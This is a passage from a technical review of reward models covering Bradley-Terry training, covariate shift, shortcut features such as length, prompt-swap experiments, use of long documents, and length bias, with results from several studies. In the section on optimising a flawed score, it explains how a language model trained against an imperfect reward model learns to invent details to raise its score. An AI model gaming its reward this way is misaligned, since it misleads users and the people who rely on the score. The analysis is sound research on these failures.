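so a unit of faithfulness is worth three units of detail. A Bradley-Terry model with the same two features has to estimate the two weights from preference pairs. But all the training responses are equally faithful, perhaps because the prompts are short questions with no documents to misreport. The loss depends on the gap between the two scores, which is

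(detail weight × difference in detail) + (faithfulness weight × difference in faithfulness).

The second term is zero in every training pair. Training recovers the correct detail weight of 1 but doesn't change the faithfulness weight, which stays at 0 if it starts there.

In a new pair, response A has one more unit of detail and response B has one more unit of faithfulness. The model scores A one point higher and predicts a σ(1) = 73% chance that A is preferred. The true gap is 1 − 3 = −2, so A's real chance is σ(−2) = 12%.

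Ten times as much data of the same kind would estimate the detail weight more precisely but leave the faithfulness weight at 0. A validation split from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model predicts exactly the right probabilities whenever two responses are equally faithful.

A small amount of different data would help far more. If the developers added 80 pairs that differed only in faithfulness, by one unit, the more faithful response should win σ(3) = 95% of the time, or 76 times out of 80. The fitted weight would then be ln(76/4) = 2.9, give or take about 1. Any weight above 1 would rank the new pair correctly. The real task is much harder because a network also has to learn to recognise faithfulness in text, but the example shows why the variety of the pairs can matter more than their number.

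This plausibly happens with long inputs. A response to a short training prompt can be wrong about the world, but the prompt itself contains little that the response could misreport.

### What more data guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general version of this point. They assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a reward model. Let e be the estimated weights minus the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

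√(eᵀΣe) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, and C is a constant that depends on how large the features and weights can be. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the pair differences:

Σ = average over training pairs of (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ,

where φ(A) is the list of feature values for response A.

Multiplying this out shows that the left side of the bound is the typical (root mean square) error in the model's score gaps on the training pairs. Four times as much data halves the bound. The model therefore learns to compare responses that differ in the ways the training responses did, but the theorem gives no guarantee for other differences.

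In the faithfulness example, e = (0, −3). Every pair difference has a zero in the second place, so the left side is zero even though one weight is off by 3. Mathematicians call such a measure a semi-norm because it can be zero when the error isn't. If a few training pairs differ in faithfulness, the left side is no longer zero, but the bound still allows a large error in that weight. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover poorly.

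The example is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Covariate shift can also cause errors when a feature did vary in training but its new values are far outside the old range. Suppose readers value d units of detail at d − d²/20, so that adding detail helps up to 10 units and hurts after that. All training responses have between 0 and 2 units. Over that range the curve is almost straight, and a linear model fits it well with a weight of about 0.9. The model predicts a 99.9% probability that readers prefer a response with 18 units to one with 10, but the true probability is 4%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true reward is linear.

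### Shortcut features

Qualities often vary together. If a stronger language model wrote most of the chosen responses, they may be both more detailed and more faithful than the rejected ones. Take the extreme case in which the two always rise and fall by the same amount. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and every pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits equally well:

| Detail weight | Faithfulness weight | Training pair: chosen response is one unit better on both | New pair: A has more detail, B is more faithful |
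|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 98% for the chosen response | 12% for A |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

No amount of training or validation data from this source could distinguish the three models. In this toy model, training with both weights starting at zero would end at the middle row, because both receive the same updates. A network may well end up closer to the bottom row, since it can detect detail from the response alone but has to compare the response with the documents to judge faithfulness. Detail would then be a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the training labels better than its real contribution to quality justifies. Response length is probably the best-known shortcut.

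Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models are especially likely to fail outside their training data. Since the labels don't include reasons, the model has to rely on patterns across the dataset. If most chosen responses are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. Like Huang and colleagues, they attribute errors in mathematics to the lack of written reasoning. They conclude that Bradley-Terry models are suitable only for judging qualities that always matter and are visible on the surface, such as style.

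They offer this as theory and don't measure it. The conclusion also seems too strong, because a general preference for polished writing couldn't explain how well the classifier INF-ORM rejects off-target answers in the focus domain of RewardBench 2.

The argument about labels also applies to generative judges trained only on whether their verdicts are right. In one such judge, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, Wang and colleagues found that 44% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. They also trained two judges of their own, rewarding one only for correct verdicts and the other also for critiques that matched human ones. The verdict-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for the other. It relied more on words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed", while the other relied more on words like "incorrect" and "unrelated". These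 results are what one would expect if verdict-only training rewards surface impressions in generative models too, although a critique may not reveal what decided the verdict.

### Optimising a score that is wrong in places

A reward model's error that rarely matters on a benchmark can matter much more once a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score. In the first example, the language model could invent details, gaining one unit of detail for each unit of faithfulness it loses. Each such trade raises the score by 1 and lowers the true reward by 2. The reward model's training pairs contained no such responses, but training the language model to maximise the score encourages them.

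Zhu and colleagues show that a larger training set needn't prevent this kind of failure, and that a good fit to the preference data doesn't guarantee a good policy. In their example, a policy chooses among four responses by picking the one with the highest fitted reward. At any sample size above one, the true reward of its choice is on average at least 0.1 below that of the best response.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a "pessimistic" method that can make a better choice from the same data. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly, and its shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They think this justifies the common practice of keeping the policy close to the original language model during training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

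The theorem uses a constructed problem to show that the usual method can fail even when the data are good enough for another method to succeed. We can't infer from it how often this happens with real reward models.

### Experiments that shift the prompts or the responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the prompts and responses separately. They first tested a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, on pairs of English summaries similar to its training data. They then translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German. Apart from translation errors, this should not change which summary is better.

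| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| translated | translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs should be right on about 80 of them.

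Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the source texts lowered it by 2.0. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that both summaries share a source text, so part of any effect it has on their scores cancels out. Another is that the model may have relied little on the source text, since its accuracy fell less than expected even when random words replaced the source.

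LeVine and colleagues also damaged the English texts by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With moderate damage to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. The most misleading inputs were therefore the moderately damaged ones, which still looked fairly normal. Fluent long reports might have a similar effect on a model trained on short answers, but results from scrambled summaries don't show that they do.

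The study tested an "energy score" for detecting such inputs automatically. The score is −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is low when the two rewards are high. It is higher for translated summaries than for ordinary ones 73% of the time, and higher for translated source texts 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the score depends on the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine.

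A second study shows that two models can fit the same preferences equally well and still differ on new data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary classifiers with the rewards implied by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model nevertheless implies a reward for each response,

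r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss too, with this expression as the score.

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on each of three preference datasets, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out data from the same source and on five other datasets. On data from the same source, the classifier beat the implied reward in 52% of the comparisons, nearly a tie. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. They reported that the implied reward lost 3% accuracy on average under distribution shift, and 7% at most.

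The classifier did better in two smaller tests, one with new prompts and one with new responses. In the first, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of annotators. In the second, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but versions of Llama 3 wrote the responses and GPT-4 labelled them.

The loss and the data were the same, so the difference must come from how each model turns text into a score or from how the researchers trained it. They used two passes over the data for DPO and one for the classifiers, with different learning rates. The difference did not show on familiar data, where the models nearly tied.

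### Does another loss do better on the same data?

If the Bradley-Terry loss were the main problem, other losses should generalise better from the same pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on short material in *Poolwise*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, with five runs for each loss. They then tested the models on 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer collection, where the responses came from other sources and different annotators rated them using a different procedure.

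The main alternative to Bradley-Terry was regression, which trains the model to predict each response's helpfulness rating. The table shows average pairwise accuracy on HelpSteer and the results of a test of selection across prompts. For that test, the researchers pooled all the responses, kept the 30% with the highest scores and averaged their human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average of 2.83.

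| Loss | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B | Selected rating, 0.6B | Selected rating, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 69.1% | 68.1% | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Bradley-Terry | 63.2% | 66.8% | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| Bradley-Terry with rating gap | 65.6% | 66.8% | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| Regression on chosen/rejected labels | 61.1% | 62.9% | 2.96 | 3.05 |

Regression on ratings has the highest accuracy at both model sizes. It leads Bradley-Terry by 6 points for the smaller model but by only 1.3 for the larger one. The interval for the 1.3-point lead is −0.8 to 3.3, so the two methods may be equally accurate at the larger size.

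Regression also had better information, because it was trained on a rating for each response, while Bradley-Terry was trained only on which response was preferred. The test labels are also helpfulness ratings, and in 18% of the training pairs the preferred response didn't have the higher helpfulness rating. For the last row, the researchers removed this advantage by training the regression model on a 1 for each chosen response and a 0 for each rejected one. It then did no better than Bradley-Terry on pairs at either size.

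The advantage seems to come mostly from the ratings, though the loss function may matter for the smaller model. Adding the rating gap to the Bradley-Terry loss closed less than half of the 6-point difference in accuracy. The rest could come from the overall level of the ratings, which the gap omits, or from how regression uses them.

The larger models also show that methods with similar validation scores can differ in accuracy on other data. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, regression on ratings, Bradley-Terry and regression on chosen/rejected labels all scored about 75%, with the last marginally ahead. On HelpSteer, regression on chosen/rejected labels was about four points behind Bradley-Terry. Five Bradley-Terry runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 62.5% to 71.4% on HelpSteer, while regression on ratings ranged from 67.2% to 69.3%. One would expect this if many solutions fit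 the training pairs and small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches.

Selection across prompts is a weakness of the Bradley-Terry loss. The larger regression model's selections average 0.18 rating points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, which is a fifth of the gap between random selection (2.83) and perfect selection (3.73).

But released models trained on preferences do much better than these small ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three of them with about 8 billion parameters, and the models' selections average 3.20 to 3.27. Three models of similar size trained on ratings reach 3.28 to 3.33, and two of those were trained with HelpSteer ratings. So preference training can produce scores that are useful across prompts, even though the loss doesn't require it.

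### Do generative models learn more from the same pairs?

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers with generative models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained both on the same pairs for each of three tasks: helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. One group of generative models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs and reinforces those with the right verdict. These models did substantially worse than plain Bradley-Terry classifiers.

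The pairwise GRPO judge based on Qwen2.5-7B got only 53.7% on mathematics, close to guessing. Formatting errors probably account for part of this, since the team didn't teach the models an output format before reinforcement learning. But RM-R1, which had been taught one, reached only 55.9% after further training on the same data.

The most accurate models combined written reasoning with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. In this method, called BTPO, the model first writes its thoughts about one response. It then answers the question "Is this response good?", and the probability of "Yes" serves as the response's strength:

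P(A preferred to B) = p(Yes | A) / (p(Yes | A) + p(Yes | B)).

This is the original form of the Bradley-Terry model, except that each strength now depends on text the model generates. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method reached 85.4% on mathematics. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it reached 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for a plain Bradley-Terry classifier.

Feng and colleagues then removed the weight in the BTPO update that makes the model learn most from pairs it currently gets wrong. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has this weight too. Without the weight, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics and from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, so this Bradley-Terry component helped, at least in this setup.

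These test pairs were mostly similar to the training pairs, so the results show that written reasoning can help a Bradley-Terry model, but they don't show that it protects against distribution shift. On the Reddit stories discussed earlier, the two kinds of model performed equally well when neither wrote out its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared reward models on seven benchmarks. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the classifiers average 66–69% and the generative models 58–65%. At larger sizes, their own 32-billion-parameter generative judge averages 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter classifier. They infer that generative models benefit more from size. That may be true, but the models also differ in training data and base model, which could also explain the pattern.

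Their ablation is a fairer test of the effect of extra information in the labels. It compared two 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the same pairs with the same settings, except that one was also rewarded for the quality of its critiques. That judge scored higher on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for it and 61.6% for the other judge, but its seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two points than three. As in the HelpSteer experiment, labels that include more than which response won seem to improve accuracy on new data.

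Another part of the same study shows that regression can also fail when the data shifts. Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, by minimising squared error, to estimate critique quality where human critiques were missing. The model became less accurate as reinforcement learning changed the judge's critiques, but it stayed accurate when they kept retraining it on the latest ones.

### A fault in the objective itself

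The clearest evidence against the Bradley-Terry objective comes from a language model trained to predict physical outcomes, not from a reward model. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model to give a probability to each of 12 outcomes of a simulated robot pushing a cube. Its predictions were accurate at first. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge correctly stated which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

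Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in simulated runs of the same push. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

As a simpler example, suppose a ball lands on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. A judge says which of two places is closer to where it landed. The middle beats the left whenever the ball lands on the right, which is half the time, and likewise beats the right half the time. The left and right also beat each other half the time. Because every comparison is even, the Bradley-Terry model gives each place a probability of one third, including the middle, where the ball never lands. More comparisons would not change this answer. A loss that used the judge's rule could recover the correct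 probabilities, because a ball in the middle would produce ties between left and right, and no such ties occur.

This exact distortion doesn't apply to reward models, because they don't predict how often a response will occur, but Shi and colleagues connect their result to a proof about preferences by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as what each annotator needs, Bradley-Terry training on uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by their average chance of winning, and this ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. When the pairs aren't drawn uniformly, even the ranking by chance of winning can change, as it did in 107 of 153 conditions in the robot experiment. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which responses its developers chose to pair. Rating responses individually avoids this in principle, because the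 label doesn't depend on a comparison with another response.

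## Do reward models use the context they are given?

A reward model can score a response on the response's own qualities, such as tone, detail and safety, or on how well it fits the input. Tang and colleagues suspect that existing models mostly score the response's own qualities, and attribute the low scores on Long-RewardBench to this. On short prompts, this would reduce accuracy only slightly, because the better answer often also reads better. But it would not help distinguish "90 days" from "30 days" in the contract example.

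Most of the reward models that researchers have tested on short inputs take the prompt into account, since their scores change a great deal when researchers swap it for a different one. It is much less clear how well these models check a response against a long document.

### A score in three parts

One can write any reward as

r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y),

where f depends only on the prompt, g only on the response, and h on the combination of the two. For two responses to the same prompt, the gap in scores is

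r(x,A) − r(x,B) = [g(A) − g(B)] + [h(x,A) − h(x,B)].

A reward can be written as f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y), where x is the prompt, including its context, and y is the response. Bradley-Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so f(x) cancels and training doesn't constrain it. g(y) has the same value whatever the context says, so only h(x, y) can measure whether a response is consistent with the context.

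But training doesn't force a model to learn h. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training examples usually contain different responses from one another. A model could therefore rank every training pair correctly using g alone. Memorising the winners wouldn't help it rank new pairs, but learning general features of good responses would. In an example from *RRM* (2024), 80% of winning responses are longer than the losing ones, so a model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time.

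Suppose the training data contained the two contract answers twice, once with a contract that sets the notice period at 90 days and once with a contract that sets it at 30. Whichever answer g scores higher is right for one contract and wrong for the other, so g alone minimises the average loss by scoring them equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each pair. If h then adds 1 to the supported answer's score and subtracts 1 from the other's, the scores differ by 2 and the loss falls to 0.13 on both pairs. Training on pairs like these would therefore make the model use the contract.

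Mao and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much of a preference has nothing to do with the prompt. They look for the number d that makes the remaining preference even on average,

average of σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B) − d) = 1/2,

over the prompts that could have produced the two responses. If the gap is 2 under one prompt and 1 under another, equally likely prompt, d is 1.5, so most of the preference comes from the responses themselves. With gaps of 2 and −2, d is 0 and the prompt decides everything.

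### Swapping the prompt

To test how much the prompt matters, Mao and colleagues took pairs of responses from two datasets and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The score gaps from QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on common benchmarks, stayed centred on their original values, as one would expect if g dominated.

But the result covers only one model, tested on its own training data, where it had the best chance to memorise the winning responses. It is also unclear how large the gap should be under a wrong prompt, since a clear answer about tax law may still be better than a garbled one when the question was about gardening.

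Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a larger set of swaps on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt and under four random others. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 standard deviations for Tulu-3-8B-RM and by 3.2 to 3.7 for the other five. Tulu-3 scored the response highest under its own prompt 88% of the time and the others 94–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

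The response stays the same in this test, so g cancels, and random swaps should average out the prompt term f. When the test was repeated with one generic reply in place of every response, the original prompt won 19–21% of the time, the same as chance. The large drop in score therefore comes from h.

Subtler swaps had less effect. When the original prompt was replaced with one of its sub-questions, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. The smaller drop may be reasonable, since an answer to the full prompt usually covers the sub-question too.

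Ranking two on-topic responses is a different task from recognising an off-topic one. If h gives both contract answers a bonus of 3 for discussing notice periods, the bonus cancels when the model compares them. A second analysis is more relevant here because it measures how closely a model's scores follow human ratings among responses to the same prompt, and whether this changes when the model receives a wrong prompt. The ratings always refer to the right prompt. Each figure below is the rise in score, in standard deviations, when the human rating rises by one standard deviation.

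| Reward model | HelpSteer2, right prompt | HelpSteer2, wrong prompt | HelpSteer, right prompt | HelpSteer, wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
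| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If g alone determined the scores, the right and wrong prompts would give identical figures. Tulu-3 comes closest to this on HelpSteer2, where it keeps about three quarters of its agreement with the raters when given the wrong prompts. The other five models keep a third or less. On HelpSteer, three of the models tend to prefer the responses that people liked less, possibly because good answers are more specific and so more obviously wrong for another question.

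A wrong prompt might simply confuse the models. The researchers also tried a neutral instruction that contradicts nothing, and agreement with the raters fell for all six models on both datasets. The models evidently use the prompt to rank responses as well as to spot irrelevant ones.

### Is the Bradley-Terry loss responsible?

Tulu-3-8B-RM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 are both classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on preference pairs, but the wrong prompts lowered the Skywork model's scores more than three times as much as Tulu-3's. On the focus domain of RewardBench 2, where the rejected responses answer a slightly different question, the Skywork model scores 94% and Tulu-3 scores 51%. The training data are a likely cause, since the Skywork and Tulu data also produced a large gap on this domain in Malik and colleagues' controlled comparison.

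For a closer comparison of the small Qwen3 models from the previous section, the table shows how far, in standard deviations, four random wrong prompts lowered the average score.

| Training | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Regression on the rating gap only | 2.30 | 2.38 |
| Bradley-Terry with rating gap | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.88 | 2.00 |
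| Regression on chosen/rejected labels | 0.71 | 1.95 |

Plain Bradley-Terry training produces models that are less sensitive to the prompt than those trained by regression on ratings. This can't be mainly because f cancels, since f also cancels in regression on the rating gap, which gives a larger drop than plain Bradley-Terry at both sizes. Regression on chosen/rejected labels does no better than Bradley-Terry. As with accuracy on new data, most of the advantage of regression on ratings seems to come from the extra information in the ratings.

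Including the marker that ends a response mattered more than the loss. Many classifiers compute their score at this marker. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the effect of a wrong prompt shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. Software that shortens a long input by cutting off its end also removes the marker, so the model could lose much of its sensitivity to the part of the prompt that remains.

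The longest input in these tests had only 3,746 tokens, and most were far shorter. Earlier turns of a conversation did affect scores. On 163 multi-turn prompts, deleting everything before the last user message changed the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

### Removing the question from mathematics problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the whole prompt in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, a reward model picked one, and the researchers checked its final answer. They repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced with one from another problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four test sets, where N is the number of solutions per problem.

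| Solver | Reward model | N | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork-o1 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B, process | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(An outcome reward model judges a whole solution, while a process reward model judges it step by step.)

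Xu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where deleting the question lowers the result by only 0.4 points. But selection adds only 2.1 points there, so there was little gain to lose. In the second row, selection adds 10.4 points and deleting the question removes 3.0 of them. Deleting half of the solution's steps has about the same effect, lowering the result to 32.2 or 32.6 depending on which half is deleted. The question matters more for these Llama models than the paper's conclusion suggests.

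Surprisingly, most of the benefit remains without the question, probably because solutions tend to repeat the relevant facts. If a solution begins by dividing 60 miles by 2 hours, a reader can guess much of the problem. An answer of "90 days" to a question about a contract gives no such help, so we shouldn't expect a reward model to do as well without the contract.

The results with the wrong questions are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. If the scores depended on g alone, the wrong questions would change nothing, because the solutions are the same. Instead, they remove the benefit of selection for the Llama models and make the results slightly worse than with no selection.

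In another test, the researchers kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones. This changed the scores more than deleting or swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The Skywork-o1 model must have been comparing specific details of the prompt with the solution, which is close to what a judge must do with a contract.

These reward models were trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the Bradley-Terry loss. It does show that a reward model can judge many responses well without the prompt and still use the prompt when it has one.

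### Responses based on supplied documents

Unlike a mathematics question, a contract contains mostly text that is irrelevant to any one answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents related to a question and a language model answers from them, raises a similar problem. A good reward model should check the answer against those documents.

*RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tests this with 1,485 pairs and 45 reward models, including classifiers and generative judges. The most accurate, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, reached 78.3%. By comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of the same judge scores 89.0% on the original RewardBench. Language models trained specifically for RAG were only 0.6% better on the benchmark than the models they were built from, so learning to answer from documents didn't do much for their ability to judge such answers. (For LLM judges there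 is a similar benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, which Austin Xu, Srijan Bansal and colleagues published in 2025.)

The score of 78.3% suggests that judging answers based on documents is difficult even for strong models. It is weaker evidence that they ignore the documents, because reward models also score much lower on one benchmark of short questions and answers than on another. On Long-form RewardBench, reward models were about as accurate on answers based on retrieved documents as on ordinary chat.

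In their summary test, LeVine and colleagues replaced the source text with random words. The result is better evidence for the hypothesis, but it covers only one small, older model.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested safety judges, which decide whether a request or response is safe. It compared judges that saw only the request with judges that also received information explaining it. The added context consistently improved decisions on one dataset, so the judges did use it there, but it had no significant effect on the other. Completely irrelevant text changed most judges' performance very little.

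The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why accuracy falls with length. A judge that ignored the contract would have the same mediocre accuracy whether the contract was 600 tokens long or 60,000. Yet in Tang and colleagues' preliminary study, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B went from near-perfect accuracy on short documents to below 50% at 4,000 tokens. A judge that relied only on how the responses read should not show this drop unless the responses themselves gave fewer clues in the longer group. The results fit better with a judge that uses a short document but can't keep track of a longer one, or stops giving usable verdicts.

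Scoring the Long-RewardBench pairs again with the documents deleted would be a simple way to check whether the classifiers use them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gets 72% of the pairs right with the documents. If it still got 70% right without them, its high score would reflect differences in the responses, such as signs that one came from a weaker model. If it fell to 50%, the classifier would have to be using the documents. Tang and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the 72% doesn't show how much the classifier used the documents.

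### Attention to the relevant passage

Tang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside a model. An attention head is a part of a language model that weights and combines information from earlier tokens. The researchers used a synthetic task whose context contains supporting facts, misleading facts and irrelevant text, and measured the role of each kind of token in two ways.

Their first measure, the fact retrieval score, looks at the k tokens with the highest weights in a given head:

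score = (key tokens among the top k) / (all key tokens).

If the supporting facts take up 20 tokens and 5 of them are in the top k, the score is 0.25. Tang and colleagues calculate this score as the model generates its answer and average it over the attention heads.

The second measure estimates how much each token affects the prediction. For each head, it multiplies the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. It then adds up the absolute values. A token with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 5 contributes 0.10, while one with a weight of 0.20 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.02. The first token therefore has five times the estimated influence, even though it gets a tenth of the attention.

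Tang and colleagues found that the model gave too little attention to key tokens that had a strong influence according to the gradients, and too much to irrelevant text. They conclude that misplaced attention leads to wrong answers, and cite the analysis as evidence that reward models fail to connect responses with the critical parts of the context.

The gradient result is some evidence that reward models do use the key facts, because a model that ignored them wouldn't be so sensitive to them. Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter. If 10 heads out of 1,000 find every supporting fact and the rest find none, the average score is only 0.01, although those 10 may be enough to pass the information on. The second measure also ignores sign, so it can't distinguish tokens that help the prediction from tokens that harm it.

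The task also differs from a classifier's. A generative model, which the appendix doesn't name, has to find facts in an artificial context.

Changing the document would be a better test of what caused a reward model's preference than measuring attention, because even a perfect measurement of attention wouldn't establish the cause. For example, one could change a contract's notice period from 90 days to 30, leave both answers and the other 60,000 tokens as they are, and see whether the preference reverses.

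## How do length bias, error position and training length affect accuracy?

Papers on long text often conflate three problems. A reward model may score longer responses higher whatever their quality, which researchers call length bias. It may miss an error because thousands of other tokens surround the error. Or it may work well at the lengths in its training data but badly on longer text. These problems may need different fixes, since training on longer responses may do nothing for a model that rewards padding. There is little evidence that classifiers fail on long responses because their training data were short. The accuracy of generative judges seems to depend more on training length.

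### From rewarding length to penalising it

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Bradley-Terry classifiers on three datasets whose responses averaged between 45 and 236 tokens. On all three, scores rose strongly with length. The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On web questions, simulated annotators preferred the resulting language model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the learned reward. (The annotators were LLMs, which may themselves favour long answers.)

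They also tried to stop the reward model from learning about length. One method balanced the training pairs so that, for any difference in length, the longer response was preferred about half the time. Another used data augmentation. Each cell below gives the reward model's pairwise accuracy, then the correlation between score and length.

| Training data | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
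|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With augmentation | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on both sets of questions but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, which left the web model barely better than guessing. Some loss was expected because longer responses win slightly more often in all three datasets. On the dialogues, balancing hardly changed the correlation, presumably because the model relied on another feature that correlates with length. Augmentation lowered the correlation by a third to a half without reducing accuracy, so part of the models' preference for length was unnecessary for their accuracy.

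Some newer classifiers have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers on school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 words, and a wordier version of the correct one of about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or wordy.

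An older classifier built on DeBERTa usually picked the correct solution when it was wordy, but did no better than guessing when it was short. Several newer classifiers did worse when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

The direction of the bias also depends on how it is measured. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the classifiers that gave wordy mathematics answers lower scores, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (0.61 for the DeBERTa model). The 0.27 figure pools responses to different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores overall. The relevant correlation for choosing a response is between score and length among answers to the same prompt.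 Its average size was only 0.10 across the five classifiers on general chat prompts with 64 answers each.

The penalty in mathematics does not seem to carry over to long writing either. On the writing part of Long-form RewardBench, where the chosen responses are longer on average, the same Skywork model picks the best of four responses 74.5% of the time.

### When the worse answer is more elaborate

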